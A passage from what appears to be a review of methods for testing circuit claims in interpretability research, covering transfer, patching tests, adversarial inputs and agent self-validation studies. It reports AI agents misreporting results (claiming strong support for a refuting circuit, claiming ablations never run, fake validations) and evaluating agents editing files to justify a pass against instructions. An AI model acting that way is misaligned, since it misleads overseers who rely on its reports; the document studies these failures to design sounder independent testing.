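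$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own band}}.$$

A value of 100% means the edges help equally in every band, and a value near 0% means they do something specific to their own band. The values ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, so edges that ACDC selected only for rare words were almost as useful for common ones. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most conditions shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable when the researchers patched them between bands.

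A negative result like this could mean that the method can't detect real differences. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these transformers used different components for the two rules, and their method detected the difference in all six. They didn't look for specialization at particular token positions or inside components, so their conclusion covers only connections between whole components.

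This result conflicts less with Rai and colleagues' than it seems to, because changing how common the words are alters the input much less than replacing names with letters or asking about a different box. The results agree where the tasks are most similar, since all nine pairs in Rai and colleagues' own sequence task transferred both ways.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of answers right on common words, but circuits for common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words kept more edges. Rai and colleagues fixed the number of edges, so size can't explain the one-way failures they found. But fixing the number could also cause failures if one version of a task needs more edges than another.

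### Testing edges or whole components

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the same circuit can score very differently depending on what the tester keeps intact. In an edge-level test, only the edges in the circuit carry their normal signals, and all other edges carry signals from a donor. In a source-level test (often called node-level), the tester keeps all outgoing edges of every component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the source-level test.

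The looser test can miss a mistake, for example in the running-fraction model frac_prevs. Suppose an agent correctly names the MLP and the head, but claims that the MLP sends its marks straight to the output instead of to the head. The tester runs this circuit on (c, x, a), using (x, x, a) as the donor. At edge level, the connection from the MLP to the head isn't in the claimed circuit, so the head gets the donor's marks, 1, 1 and 0. The last output is 2/3 instead of 1/3, and the claim fails. At source level, the tester keeps all of the MLP's outgoing edges because one of them is in the claimed circuit. The head then gets the right marks and the last output is 1/3, so the claim passes even though the wiring is wrong.

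Agents that explain whole heads and MLPs often make no precise claim about edges, so testing whole components is fair to them. But if an agent states where a component sends its output, only an edge-level test covers that part of the claim. The component-level test is looser but doesn't always give the higher score, as Miller and colleagues found when they rescored the Mary-and-John circuit.

### Inputs chosen to make the circuit fail

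Testing on random prompts estimates how often a claim fails, while a search for bad cases can reveal why it fails and find failures too rare to appear in a random sample. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that anyone who wants guarantees from a circuit needs this kind of search, because an attacker or a training process can find and exploit the exceptions. In their example, someone edits a reward model (a model that scores another model's behaviour during training) to better match human values. The model being trained may then find a situation where the edit doesn't work.

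Their Mary-and-John prompts used only eight objects. They noticed that many of the worst results involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. With donors that matched the prompt's place and object, eight of the ten worst cases involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring, when about four would be expected by chance.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. When donors could be any prompt from the task, a basketball appeared in four of the ten worst cases. A kiss also appeared in four, but all four used the same sentence about Erica and Justin, with different donors. When the researchers grouped all prompts by object, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, but it also did badly on some other objects. With eight objects, it is hard to separate romance from other properties of those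 words. A tester could try sentences about roses and love letters, with footballs and tennis rackets for comparison.

Results from a search for the worst cases need a different pass mark from results on random prompts, because a tester who tries a million pairs will usually find a worse case than one who tries a hundred, even if the circuit is the same. It makes sense to report a failure rate from random prompts and list the worst cases separately, along with how many prompts the tester tried. How bad a case looks also depends on the measure. For the circuit that completes a year, the largest divergences came from prompts with a late starting year such as 1694, where few answers are possible, and donors ending in "01", where almost any answer is possible. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the model had the same top answer.

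### New donors

Most circuit tests use donors that closely match the prompt, and a claim about a circuit can depend on that similarity. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the same circuits with two kinds of donor. In the matched runs, the donor differed from the prompt only in the details that the original researchers had varied. In the unrestricted runs, the donor could be any corrupted prompt for the task, so a sentence about a necklace at a restaurant could receive activations from one about a drink in a garden. The table shows how far the circuit's output diverged from the model's.

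| Circuit | Average, matched donors | Average, any donor | Worst, matched donors | Worst, any donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.59 | 5.15 | 8.83 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 3.91 | 9.97 | 12.07 |
| Completing a year | 0.08 | 2.09 | 0.60 | 5.31 |

For the Mary-and-John circuit, the average divergence was nearly nine times as large with unrestricted donors as with matched ones. Three-quarters of the unrestricted pairs had a divergence above 4, so a few bad prompts don't explain the difference. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same donor, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", which didn't appear in the prompt.

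The researchers defend the harsher test by citing the published account of the Mary-and-John circuit, which says the model finds the recipient without using the place or the object. If that account is right, taking those details from another sentence shouldn't matter. But less similar donors may increase context distortion. A high divergence could therefore mean that the circuit is missing something important, or that mixing two unrelated sentences has disrupted components that normally work as described.

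A smaller intervention would help tell these apart. If an agent claims that a head copies a name regardless of the object, the tester can patch only that head, using donors with different objects, places and names. The effect should depend on the donor's name, not its object or place. More generally, donors should vary every detail the claim implies is irrelevant, because donors that match the original input on those details leave them untested.

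### A different kind of intervention

A claim can also depend too much on the method that produced it. If an agent finds a circuit by patching and the tester only patches, anything misleading about patching affects both results. A different kind of evidence may not have the same weakness.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, searched for circuits without intervening, then tested them with ablation. Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on a single token in each of 2,000 inputs, and used a statistical model to group heads that tended to do so on the same inputs. Heads in a group may be working together or only responding to the same thing, so Xu zero-ablated each group and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of heads of the same size.

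In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, groups of heads found on both artificial sequences and ordinary text passed. The method failed on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Xu sorted the inputs by which blocks the model used and found a grouping about three standard deviations from chance. But ablating the group improved the model's predictions, which showed that these heads weren't a circuit the model depended on. A larger sample would probably have made the statistical pattern look even more convincing.

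Xu got similar results when studying models partway through training. At one point, heads that attended sharply to the previous token contributed no more to the model's predictions than random heads. Other heads already mattered about two billion training tokens before their characteristic attention pattern appeared. Agents often describe heads from their attention patterns, so this is a good reason to test such descriptions with an intervention before accepting them.

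However, Xu's test is too lenient to confirm a circuit. A group can pass even if one of the five random sets does just as much damage, and a group that is no different from the random sets has a one-in-six chance of doing the most damage. Xu's clearest group consists of five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B. On the sequences used to test it, the model gave only 20 correct answers out of 2,000 (1%), and ablating the heads reduced that to 5 (0.25%). Because the model can barely do the task, it is hard to say what those heads are a circuit for.

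Xu also ran the ablations on the same inputs used to find the groups. The ablations could identify heads that are active together without affecting the output, but they could not identify a group that matters only on those inputs.

If an agent found its circuit by patching, it would be useful to test the circuit with steering. Suppose the rival explanation for frac_prevs is that the head counts a position as an "x" only if its mark is above one half. Marks copied from real donors are always about 0 or 1, so this explanation and the frozen claim predict the same result for every patch. Suppose the tester then steers by doubling the mark at position 2 of (c, x, a). The last output should rise from 1/3 to 2/3 if the head averages the marks, but stay at 1/3 if it only checks whether each mark is above one half.

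However, a true account of how the model handles real inputs could fail this test, because a mark of 2 never occurs when the model runs normally, and the model may behave differently outside its usual range. A developer who plans to steer the model needs to know about that failure, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

### When a failure refutes the claim

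Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a circuit fails on an input it wasn't found on. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso doubt that a circuit can be used to understand the model's behaviour if the two give different answers on harmless sentences from the original task. Rai and colleagues attribute such failures more to how people define the task. People grouped questions about the first and last boxes together, but the model may handle them differently, so a circuit's scope should depend on which inputs use the same computation. In their view, a failed transfer shows where the model switches from one mechanism to another.

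An agent can settle many of these disputes by stating the scope of its claim before the test. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the letter version of the Mary-and-John task, while the circuit for letters scored 0.83. That result counts against an agent that claimed to explain how the model picks the recipient in any sentence. If the agent claimed only to explain sentences with two named people, the result shows that the explanation doesn't extend to letters. The sentence about Stephen's necklace falls within both scopes, so the wrong answer there counts against either claim.

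The scope has to let someone decide whether it covers a new prompt without running the model on that prompt. Otherwise, an agent could explain away each failure by saying that the prompt must use a different mechanism. This requirement is hard to meet when the scope is based on the model's own computation. Rai and colleagues tried to find groups of prompts that share a mechanism automatically, by clustering prompts for which similar edges seemed important. For the seven pairs of versions that transferred in neither direction, the clusters mostly kept the two versions apart. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were no more consistently distinct than circuits from random groups. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster and what to do with clusters that people can't describe. Until someone solves those problems, an agent can use the clusters as suggestions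 for a scope, but it still has to put the scope into words.

An agent could also make a claim less likely to fail by stating a very narrow scope, such as sentences that start with "Then", contain two common names and mention a drink. This is allowed, but it makes the claim less useful, so testers should report the scope with the verdict so that developers can decide whether it covers their intended use. If the agent narrows the scope after a failure, for example to "any object except romantic ones", that is a new claim and must be tested on new objects.

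Even when the scope is stated, a failure could come from a wrong explanation or from a poor list of edges. Wu and Barez describe a Mary-and-John prompt for which EAP-IG couldn't find a circuit that reproduced the model's answer. When they ran it on paraphrases of the prompt, some of the resulting circuits did reproduce the answer to the original. Since such circuits existed, the problem was with the discovery method. A circuit may likewise fail on a new template because it lacks a few edges that the template needs, even if the agent described the main heads correctly.

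Patching between templates can help to show whether they share a mechanism. Suppose an agent claims that one component encodes whether the answer is the first or the second person mentioned. The tester takes that component's activation from a letter prompt where the answer is the second person and patches it into a name prompt where the answer is the first. If the model switches to the second name across many such pairs, the two templates probably share that step, even if their circuits have different edges. If the patch works within each template but not between them, the agent has some evidence for two mechanisms and should make a separate claim for each.

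## Whether the investigating agent can write and run its own test

Whoever runs any of these tests has to choose the templates and donors, write down the predictions, program the interventions and judge the results. An investigating agent can do all of this quickly, and it knows its own hypothesis better than anyone else. But it is testing its own claim, and it can make the test easier to pass at every step, often without meaning to.

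### How HyVE tests its own hypotheses

In HyVE, a single language model does the whole job. To evaluate it, Khan and colleagues wrote an answer key for their 84 small transformers, whose circuits contain 163 components (120 MLPs and 43 attention heads). They matched each component to the program step it carries out, described its role in a sentence, and gave it one of five tags. For example, an "indicator" detects a property of a token, and an "aggregator" summarizes several positions. They left out two circuits for the Mary-and-John task because a model might have memorized the published answer.

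HyVE starts with the list of components and five examples of the transformer's inputs and outputs. After observing a component and proposing a role for it, HyVE writes a validation plan that states which prediction it is testing, what it will do and what it expects to see. It then runs the experiment and answers "support" or "refute", and is instructed to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous. If three hypotheses in a row fail, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on. It sees the five tags only after finishing every component, so they can't influence its hypotheses.

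HyVE's validation step resembles a held-out test in some ways. The agent writes down its expectation before it runs the experiment, and an unclear result counts against the hypothesis. But the results are discovery data, because the agent chooses the inputs and can run the test repeatedly. The prompts that Khan and colleagues published give the agent a function that converts lists of tokens into model inputs, and the agent writes the lists. Khan and colleagues describe no inputs that HyVE withholds from the agent, and nothing stops the agent from validating a hypothesis on the same sequences that suggested it. The agent can also run code up to five times for each of three hypotheses, which allows up to 15 validation runs per component.

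Whether an agent can write and run its own test matters even if the agent doesn't cheat. If it thinks that the MLP in frac_prevs marks each "x", it would naturally test this by swapping an "x" for another letter. But if it writes only three-letter sequences, like the example in its instructions, it can't tell whether the attention head averages over all the marks or only the last three.

The table shows how HyVE did with four language models.

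| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the role descriptions as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the lower grade counted. Each judge gave slightly higher grades than the other to task descriptions from its own model, but both ranked the four models in the same order on task descriptions. Their grades also agreed well with those of two human judges.

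The quality of the role descriptions is the best evidence on whether an agent can approve its own claims. Claude's descriptions averaged 0.58, which means that at most 58% of them were fully correct. Yet Claude reached a "support" verdict within three rounds more reliably than any other model, so its own tests probably approved quite a few incomplete or wrong descriptions. Khan and colleagues don't report how often a hypothesis marked "support" was false, which a developer deciding whether to trust the agent would most want to know.

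The task descriptions are weaker evidence about the circuit, because an agent can describe the task correctly even if it has misunderstood every component. HyVE writes the descriptions last, using the component roles and the five examples, and is instructed to follow the examples if the two conflict.

### Sound plans and working code

An agent can propose a plausible validation plan that doesn't test its hypothesis. One transformer in the benchmark labels each word of a message as spam or not, and its first-layer MLP checks each word against a list of spam keywords. An agent proposed that this MLP detects spam patterns by combining features of earlier words. It planned to patch the MLP's output on spam words and ablate one neuron, expecting the model to do worse. But the model would also do worse if the MLP looked only at the current word. To test the claim about earlier words, the agent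 could have replaced "offer" in "Hi, offer, free" with a harmless word and checked whether the MLP's output on "free" changed.

Two people rated plans like this for 17 components per model, and the lower rating counted. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but the scores are rough. It beat Claude by 8 points out of a possible 34, and the raters' agreement was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Language models that graded all the plans ranked the four models in the same order, which makes the ranking more believable than the exact scores.

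GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans but often couldn't carry them out. Only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% of Claude's. Common mistakes included giving arrays the wrong shape, misusing library functions and miscounting positions because of the special token at the start of each sequence. If each run had an independent 52% chance of working, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But many of GPT-5.4's validation attempts failed, so its errors must have tended to occur together. Khan and colleagues suggest giving agents a more restricted set of tools. Having one model write the plan and another write the code would also be worth trying, but they didn't test this.

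The agent's own experiments still help. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation loop, the quality of the role descriptions fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with Claude and from 0.59 to 0.53 with Gemini, but hardly changed with the other two models. Removing the observation stage lowered quality by about as much for Claude and Gemini. Self-testing therefore looks useful for improving a claim, much like careful observation, but deciding whether others should accept the claim is a separate task.

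Agents may also skip the test if nothing forces them to run one. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues gave the same information to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed stages. Claude Code intervened on the transformer in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the transformer. Yet Claude Code and HyVE each described 76.7% of the tasks correctly, so scoring only the task descriptions would not have revealed the difference. HyVE did describe the components better.

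### When the report contradicts the experiment

Claude Code's shortcuts were easy to find because someone read the record of what it had done. *The Story is Not the Science* did this on a larger scale, with 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten investigating open questions such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories for research by people. MechEvalAgent, a set of evaluating agents, inspected and reran each piece, and human experts checked the same work.

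In the worst case, an agent looked for the circuit behind the Mary-and-John task. Run alone, its circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. The agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. That hypothesis came from the published paper, and *The Story is Not the Science* suggests that the agent may have remembered the paper's conclusion.

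Another agent ran a sensible control on its proposed circuit for recognizing unanswerable questions, comparing the effect of ablating the circuit with that of a random ablation. Ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as the random ablation, but the agent still claimed the circuit was important. An agent studying acronyms computed one of its main scores on only the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, while the score on the full dataset was 0.72. The shortcut made the circuit look slightly worse, but readers of the report could not have known that.

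In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Tan (2025) described an agent whose "validation" never ran the model. Its code only checked whether each component was on a list of permitted ones. Tan also said that agents sometimes claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none.

Secret inputs would not have prevented most of these mistakes. The agent with the −4.2% circuit misreported a result that already refuted its claim. A check that never runs the model gives the same answer on any set of prompts. Secret inputs would help with the 20 examples if the tester also ran the code and used every input.

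People make some of these mistakes too. The human repositories passed 78.9% of MechEvalAgent's checks, compared with 75.0% for the agents' replications and 75.7% for their open-ended research. One human repository had no code for two of the experiments reported in its paper. The largest difference was in reporting uncertainty. Six of the ten human repositories included error bars, significance tests or similar for their main results, while none of the 20 agent-written projects did.

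### Training an agent on the test

If a fixed formula gives the verdict, nobody can call −4.2% strong support. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) goes further and makes such a formula the agent's whole objective. The agent is a smaller network rather than a language model, and it learns by trial and error to remove edges from GPT-2 Small until only a circuit is left. It can remove a batch of edges, remove every edge leaving one component, or stop, but it can't choose the prompts, write code or comment on the results.

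Each circuit gets a score of

$$\Phi = \left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - 5\max(0,\ \tau - f),$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left from 3,000 candidates, $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness and $\tau$ is the target. The reward for each action is the change in $\Phi$. Above the target, only removing edges earns a reward. Below it, losing another 0.02 of faithfulness costs exactly as much as removing 300 edges earns.

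The network can't control how the score works, but it can still learn to exploit it, for example by choosing edges that score well only because of context distortion. Khadka therefore added checks that are not part of the reward. Ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should fail to produce it. The circuit should also contain the components that earlier researchers identified by hand.

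Circuits for seven behaviours that the network hadn't trained on did well on these checks. Faithfulness fell to about zero when Khadka ablated the circuit, and random circuits of the same size also scored zero. Researchers had already identified important components for six of the behaviours, and MechRL's circuits contained most or all of these components. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she", for example, had 628 edges and included all seven previously identified components.

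Some of these checks are easier to pass than they sound. A few hundred random edges will rarely form a working circuit, so outperforming them is weak evidence. But each attention head in GPT-2 Small has more than 400 of the roughly 32,000 edges, so a random set of 628 would include about eight edges from each head. If one edge is enough for a head to count as part of the circuit, a random circuit would usually contain all the published heads too. Khadka doesn't report how many of the published heads random circuits contain.

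The checks also don't reveal whether a circuit contains edges it doesn't need. With some extra training on the pronoun task, MechRL found a circuit of 390 edges with a faithfulness of 0.99, while ACDC found one of 67 edges with a faithfulness of 0.94. Some of the extra edges may account for the higher faithfulness, but an agent that claimed all 390 belonged to the mechanism could be wrong about many of them and still pass the checks.

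MechRL used 20 pairs of prompts for each behaviour. Khadka uses "held-out" to describe results on behaviours that were new to the network, but the paper describes no separate prompts for checking the final circuits. MechRL also ran the trained network several times on each behaviour and kept the most faithful circuit, so the reported faithfulness may be slightly too high because choosing the best result partly selects for luck.

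### Giving the test to another agent

MechEvalAgent shows how an independent tester might work. One agent compares the plan, code and report. Another tries to repeat the experiments from the plan and code without seeing the report, so it can't copy the published numbers. A separate agent then compares the new results with the originals. The last part tests the findings on a new model, a new example or a related task. Each evaluation runs three times, and the research passes a check only if it passes in all three runs.

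The human experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these, missed 20 and reported 51 that the experts hadn't. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the experts were authors of the study and only one examined each project. Counting a failure even if it appeared in only one of three runs also increases the number of extra problems. Some of those 51 were probably harmless, since MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed only 30 to 40% of the time about whether code was redundant. But the experts had also missed serious problems, including the score based on 20 examples.

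A tester needs to run the experiments, not just read about them. *The Story is Not the Science* also tried a version of MechEvalAgent that saw only the final report and another that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%, compared with more than 80% for the full system. Both versions marked too much of the research as failing.

The evaluating agents were also biased. In early runs, they sometimes edited the files they were evaluating to justify a pass, even though their instructions forbade it. They also played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. Stricter instructions nearly solved the problem, but the agents still sometimes changed code they were supposed to copy exactly. The researchers restricted access to the files and tracked changes to them. An organization relying on such a tester should do the same, because file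 permissions prevent edits that agents might make despite their instructions.

MechEvalAgent's check on new data was the part most like a held-out test, but also the least demanding. A finding passed if the evaluating agent could confirm it on at least one new example, and the agent had up to three attempts to find suitable data. If a claim were true of only half of all new examples and each attempt tried one at random, the claim would have an 87.5% chance of passing. None of the 20 agent-written projects, including the one with the −4.2% circuit, failed any generalization check.

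*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar separation into the research process, with different agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, verification and deciding what to revise. Each agent works in its own context and passes files to the others, so the verification agent doesn't inherit the conversation that led to the claim. That agent checks whether the reported numbers come from completed experiments. If the results support the claim, it also tests whether they hold up with a different method, dataset or model. The work ends if the results pass; otherwise, GPT-5.4 gives a separate review to help decide what to revise.

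This protects against some of the failures in the 30 projects. A verification agent that traces every number back to an experiment should detect an ablation that never happened. But Claude Opus 4.7 ran all four agents in Mechanist's case studies. Separate contexts stop the verifier from seeing the earlier reasoning, but it may still make the same mistakes as the other agents, such as treating a vague ablation as a test of a specific role. GPT-5.4 reviews results only when the verifier doesn't approve them, so it never reviews a claim that the verifier wrongly approves.

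The larger weakness is that Mechanist acts on the verifier's feedback. If the verifier finds a problem, Mechanist revises the hypothesis or experiment and verifies it again, until it considers the conclusions reliable or runs out of revisions. This is a sensible way to do research, but once Mechanist has seen the results on a dataset, that dataset is part of discovery. A claim that holds up after four rounds of feedback therefore still needs a final test on new inputs. Mechanist's library of methods calls for checking a circuit's faithfulness on held-out inputs, but to serve as the final test, those inputs would also have to stay hidden from the agents until the claim is final.

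Some evidence suggests that Mechanist runs experiments more reliably than a general agent. Wang and colleagues asked it to test the main claims of 16 recent papers without access to the papers or their code. Human experts scored it about 9 to 13 percentage points higher than Claude Code on data use, experimental design, execution and analysis. In one case, Mechanist used held-out data to choose how strongly to steer a model, while Claude Code picked a fixed strength. But Mechanist also has a library of 32 interpretability methods that Claude Code lacked, and the paper reports no comparison of Mechanist with and without its verification agent, so the higher scores may owe little to verification.

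### The case for letting the agent write the test

The best argument for leaving the test to the investigating agent is that outsiders often understand the hypothesis less well. The agent's many rounds of work on the component have shown which positions matter, which donors make sense, and which control would be misleading because a backup head takes over. Someone who reads only the finished claim may misread it and test something else, or choose an intervention that can't distinguish the claim from an obvious alternative.

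In *The Story is Not the Science*, a human expert criticized one agent for switching to another model without justification, but the code showed that it had switched because the original model failed to load. When MechEvalAgent checked whether findings held in a new model, it sometimes tested only a general statement about early layers, which the experts considered too shallow. Versions of MechEvalAgent with less access to the research made worse judgments, and their mistakes tended to be unfair to the researcher.

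GPT-5.4 scored 1.71 out of 2 for soundness, which shows that an agent can often design a good test of its own hypothesis. Khan and colleagues didn't ask outsiders to write plans for the same hypotheses, so their study can't show who would do better, though an outsider might well do worse at first.

But this is mainly an argument for giving the tester more information. The agent can share its experiments, including the failed ones, and suggest which interventions would be most informative. It can also object to a proposed test, as long as it does so before anyone runs the model. The agent can do all of this without choosing the final inputs or judging the results.

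### What to take out of the agent's hands

The agent should write the predictions, because they are part of its claim. It should write them as a rule that covers every input and intervention within the claim's scope, so that it can't predict only the cases it expects to get right. For frac_prevs, the agent could submit a short program that takes a sequence, a position and a donor mark, and returns the fraction the model should output. The tester could then draw any sequence and get an exact prediction without having to interpret the agent's description. The program must not have access to the model. Otherwise it could run the patch itself and return the result, which would be correct even if the agent didn't understand the circuit.

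The written description also has to match the program. If an agent says that a head attends mostly to each "x" but submits a program that assumes even attention, the program could pass without the description being tested. A second agent could look for such mismatches, and could write rival explanations that fit the discovery data. The tester would then favour interventions for which the rivals and the claim predict different results. The investigating agent doesn't have to trust the second agent, because a bad rival explanation only wastes a few runs.

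Control over the inputs is the most important thing to take away from the agent. The agent can propose a generator for new prompts, but someone else should check that it covers the claim's whole scope, and the tester should draw the final prompts and donors in secret. If a generator for frac_prevs produced only three-letter sequences, the test would leave out the cases most likely to refute the claim, even if the tester drew every sequence at random.

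The tester should also control the code that runs the test. For common interventions such as patching a head or replacing an MLP's output, this can be a standard program that takes the component, position and donor as settings. Researchers can check the program once on models with known circuits and reuse it for many claims. This would also have helped GPT-5.4, whose good plans often failed because of ordinary programming mistakes. If an unusual claim needs custom code from the agent, someone else should read the code and run it on a claim known to be false before using it on the real one. For example, the "validation" that only checked a list would have approved any false claim made up of permitted components.

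The tester should give the verdict, using the tolerance and pass mark chosen before the test. The tester also needs to decide in advance how to treat crashes, and should count a crashed test as unfinished. If a crash counted as a refutation, an agent might abandon a correct hypothesis because of a bug, and if the tester ignored it, an untested claim could be accepted.

| Part of the test | Investigating agent | Tester |
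|---|---|---|
| Predictions | writes a rule and submits it with the claim | checks that it covers the stated scope |
| Inputs and donors | may suggest a way to generate them | draws them and keeps them hidden |
| Code | may supply unusual interventions | runs it and tries it on a false claim |
| Verdict | may explain it afterwards | applies a rule fixed beforehand |

The tester in this table could be another AI agent, preferably running on a different model, but it should have no permission to change the claim, the data or the pass mark. Tan pointed out that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate an evaluating agent. An agent with this narrow job is easier to evaluate than one that reviews research in general, because anyone can give it a mixture of true and false claims about InterpBench models and count its mistakes.

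None of these studies compares the claims researchers would accept with and without a sealed test, so none directly measures how many wrong claims such a test would stop. HyVE's validation ablation comes closest, but it measures whether the agent's own tests improve its descriptions. The argument for separating the agent from the tester therefore rests on the failures researchers have seen and on the statistics of selection.

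The 84 circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark would be well suited to comparing an agent's own verdicts with those of a sealed test. Researchers could record HyVE's verdict on each component, run a sealed test of the same claim, and check both against the component's known role. They could then count the false claims that HyVE accepted but the sealed test rejected, and the true claims that the sealed test rejected. A full run of HyVE costs about $34 to $148 in fees for the three commercial models, so most of the work would be in writing the tests. The results would apply most directly to small transformers designed by people.

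## How often a strict test rejects a sound claim

A sealed test will reject some true claims. Nobody can count these mistakes for an ordinary language model, because nobody knows its true circuits. When a published circuit fails a test, the circuit may be wrong, or the test may require a property that a correct circuit doesn't need to have.

### Testing whether a circuit is ideal

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits. Two come from compiled models, one of which reverses a sequence while the other computes the same running fraction as frac_prevs. The other four come from trained models: the Mary-and-John and year circuits in GPT-2 Small, and circuits for induction and Python documentation in much smaller transformers.

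Each test has a null hypothesis, which the tester rejects only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. In the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in one respect, so a circuit passes unless the tester rejects that hypothesis.

The equivalence test asks whether the circuit does better than the full model about as often as it does worse. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score on a prompt minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

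$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1,$$

so the circuit should win on 40 to 60% of prompts.

For the independence test, the tester ablates the circuit and runs the rest of the model, $\bar C$. If the circuit did all the work, the scores of the remainder should carry no information about the scores of the full model $M$. The null hypothesis is that the two are statistically independent over random prompts $X$:

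$$s(\bar C(X)) \perp s(M(X)).$$

The minimality test looks for edges the circuit doesn't need. Let $\delta(e)$ be the average change in score when the tester removes edge $e$. To learn what a useless edge looks like, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume it does nothing, and remove one of its edges, $e'$. The null hypothesis is that removing a real edge nearly always matters more:

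$$P\big(\delta(e) > \delta(e')\big) > 0.9.$$

The circuit fails if even one edge clearly violates this, after a correction for the number of edges.

| Test | Two synthetic circuits | Induction | Mary and John | Year | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | unclear |

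It is unclear whether the documentation circuit is minimal, because the paper contradicts itself. The main results count it as minimal, but the appendix says that only the induction and synthetic circuits passed. The appendix adds that fewer than half of the documentation circuit's edges stood out from the random ones, which would be a clear failure. The caption of the results table also has its symbols backwards, because it says that a tick means the null hypothesis was rejected, which in these three tests would mean failing.

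None of the four circuits from trained models came close to passing the equivalence test. The Mary-and-John circuit scored higher than the model on 24% of prompts, and the others on 3 to 10%. But the test measures only how often a circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. An exact copy of the model would also fail by the formula, since it would never score higher. Shi and colleagues therefore couldn't run this test on the synthetic circuits, and counted them as passing because their scores are identical to the model's.

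In each of the three tests, an ideal circuit has at most a 5% chance of failing. That limit doesn't apply to a slightly wrong circuit, which the tests will almost always reject given enough prompts. With too few prompts, a bad circuit can pass, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often that happens. In the frac_prevs test, by contrast, too little data made a claim fail.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

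Shi and colleagues also ran two more lenient tests, in which the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special. For sufficiency, let $d(C)$ be the average squared gap between the circuit's score and the model's. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is closer to the model than a random circuit $C'$ less than 90% of the time:

$$P\big(d(C) < d(C')\big) < 0.9.$$

For partial necessity, the tester ablates each circuit and compares the damage. The null hypothesis is that ablating the proposed circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90% of the time:

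$$P\big(d(\bar C) > d(\bar C')\big) \le 0.9.$$

With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, a circuit has to win at least 96 comparisons to pass.

The published circuits did much better here. The Mary-and-John and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Ablating any of the four did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, only the documentation circuit failed this ablation test.

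For the Mary-and-John and year tasks, however, ablating the circuit with donor activations did more damage than ablating the entire model. The effect disappeared when zeros replaced the donor activations, and Shi and colleagues concluded that damage alone can't establish how good a circuit is.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the sufficiency test to circuits that its algorithm found for three of the same tasks. It lowered the threshold from 90% to 80% and repeated the sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits of each size, the test is weak, because a circuit whose true win rate is exactly 80% would win all ten comparisons 11% of the time.

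Their results also give some support to the published circuits. With the same number of attention heads, the circuits people had found were more faithful than those found by either of the two algorithms in the comparison. The Mary-and-John and year circuits can therefore fail every strict test and still be better than the available alternatives. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the first and 50% in the second with little loss, so both contain surplus edges. This surplus is a problem for a developer who wants to know exactly which edges to edit, but not for one who wants a complete list of what matters.

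### Does a low score condemn the circuit or the test?

Geng and colleagues also scored the published circuits by how often each gave the same answer as the model on held-out prompts. The last column of the table gives the average score after half of each circuit was randomly replaced, which shows how much the original choice of parts mattered.

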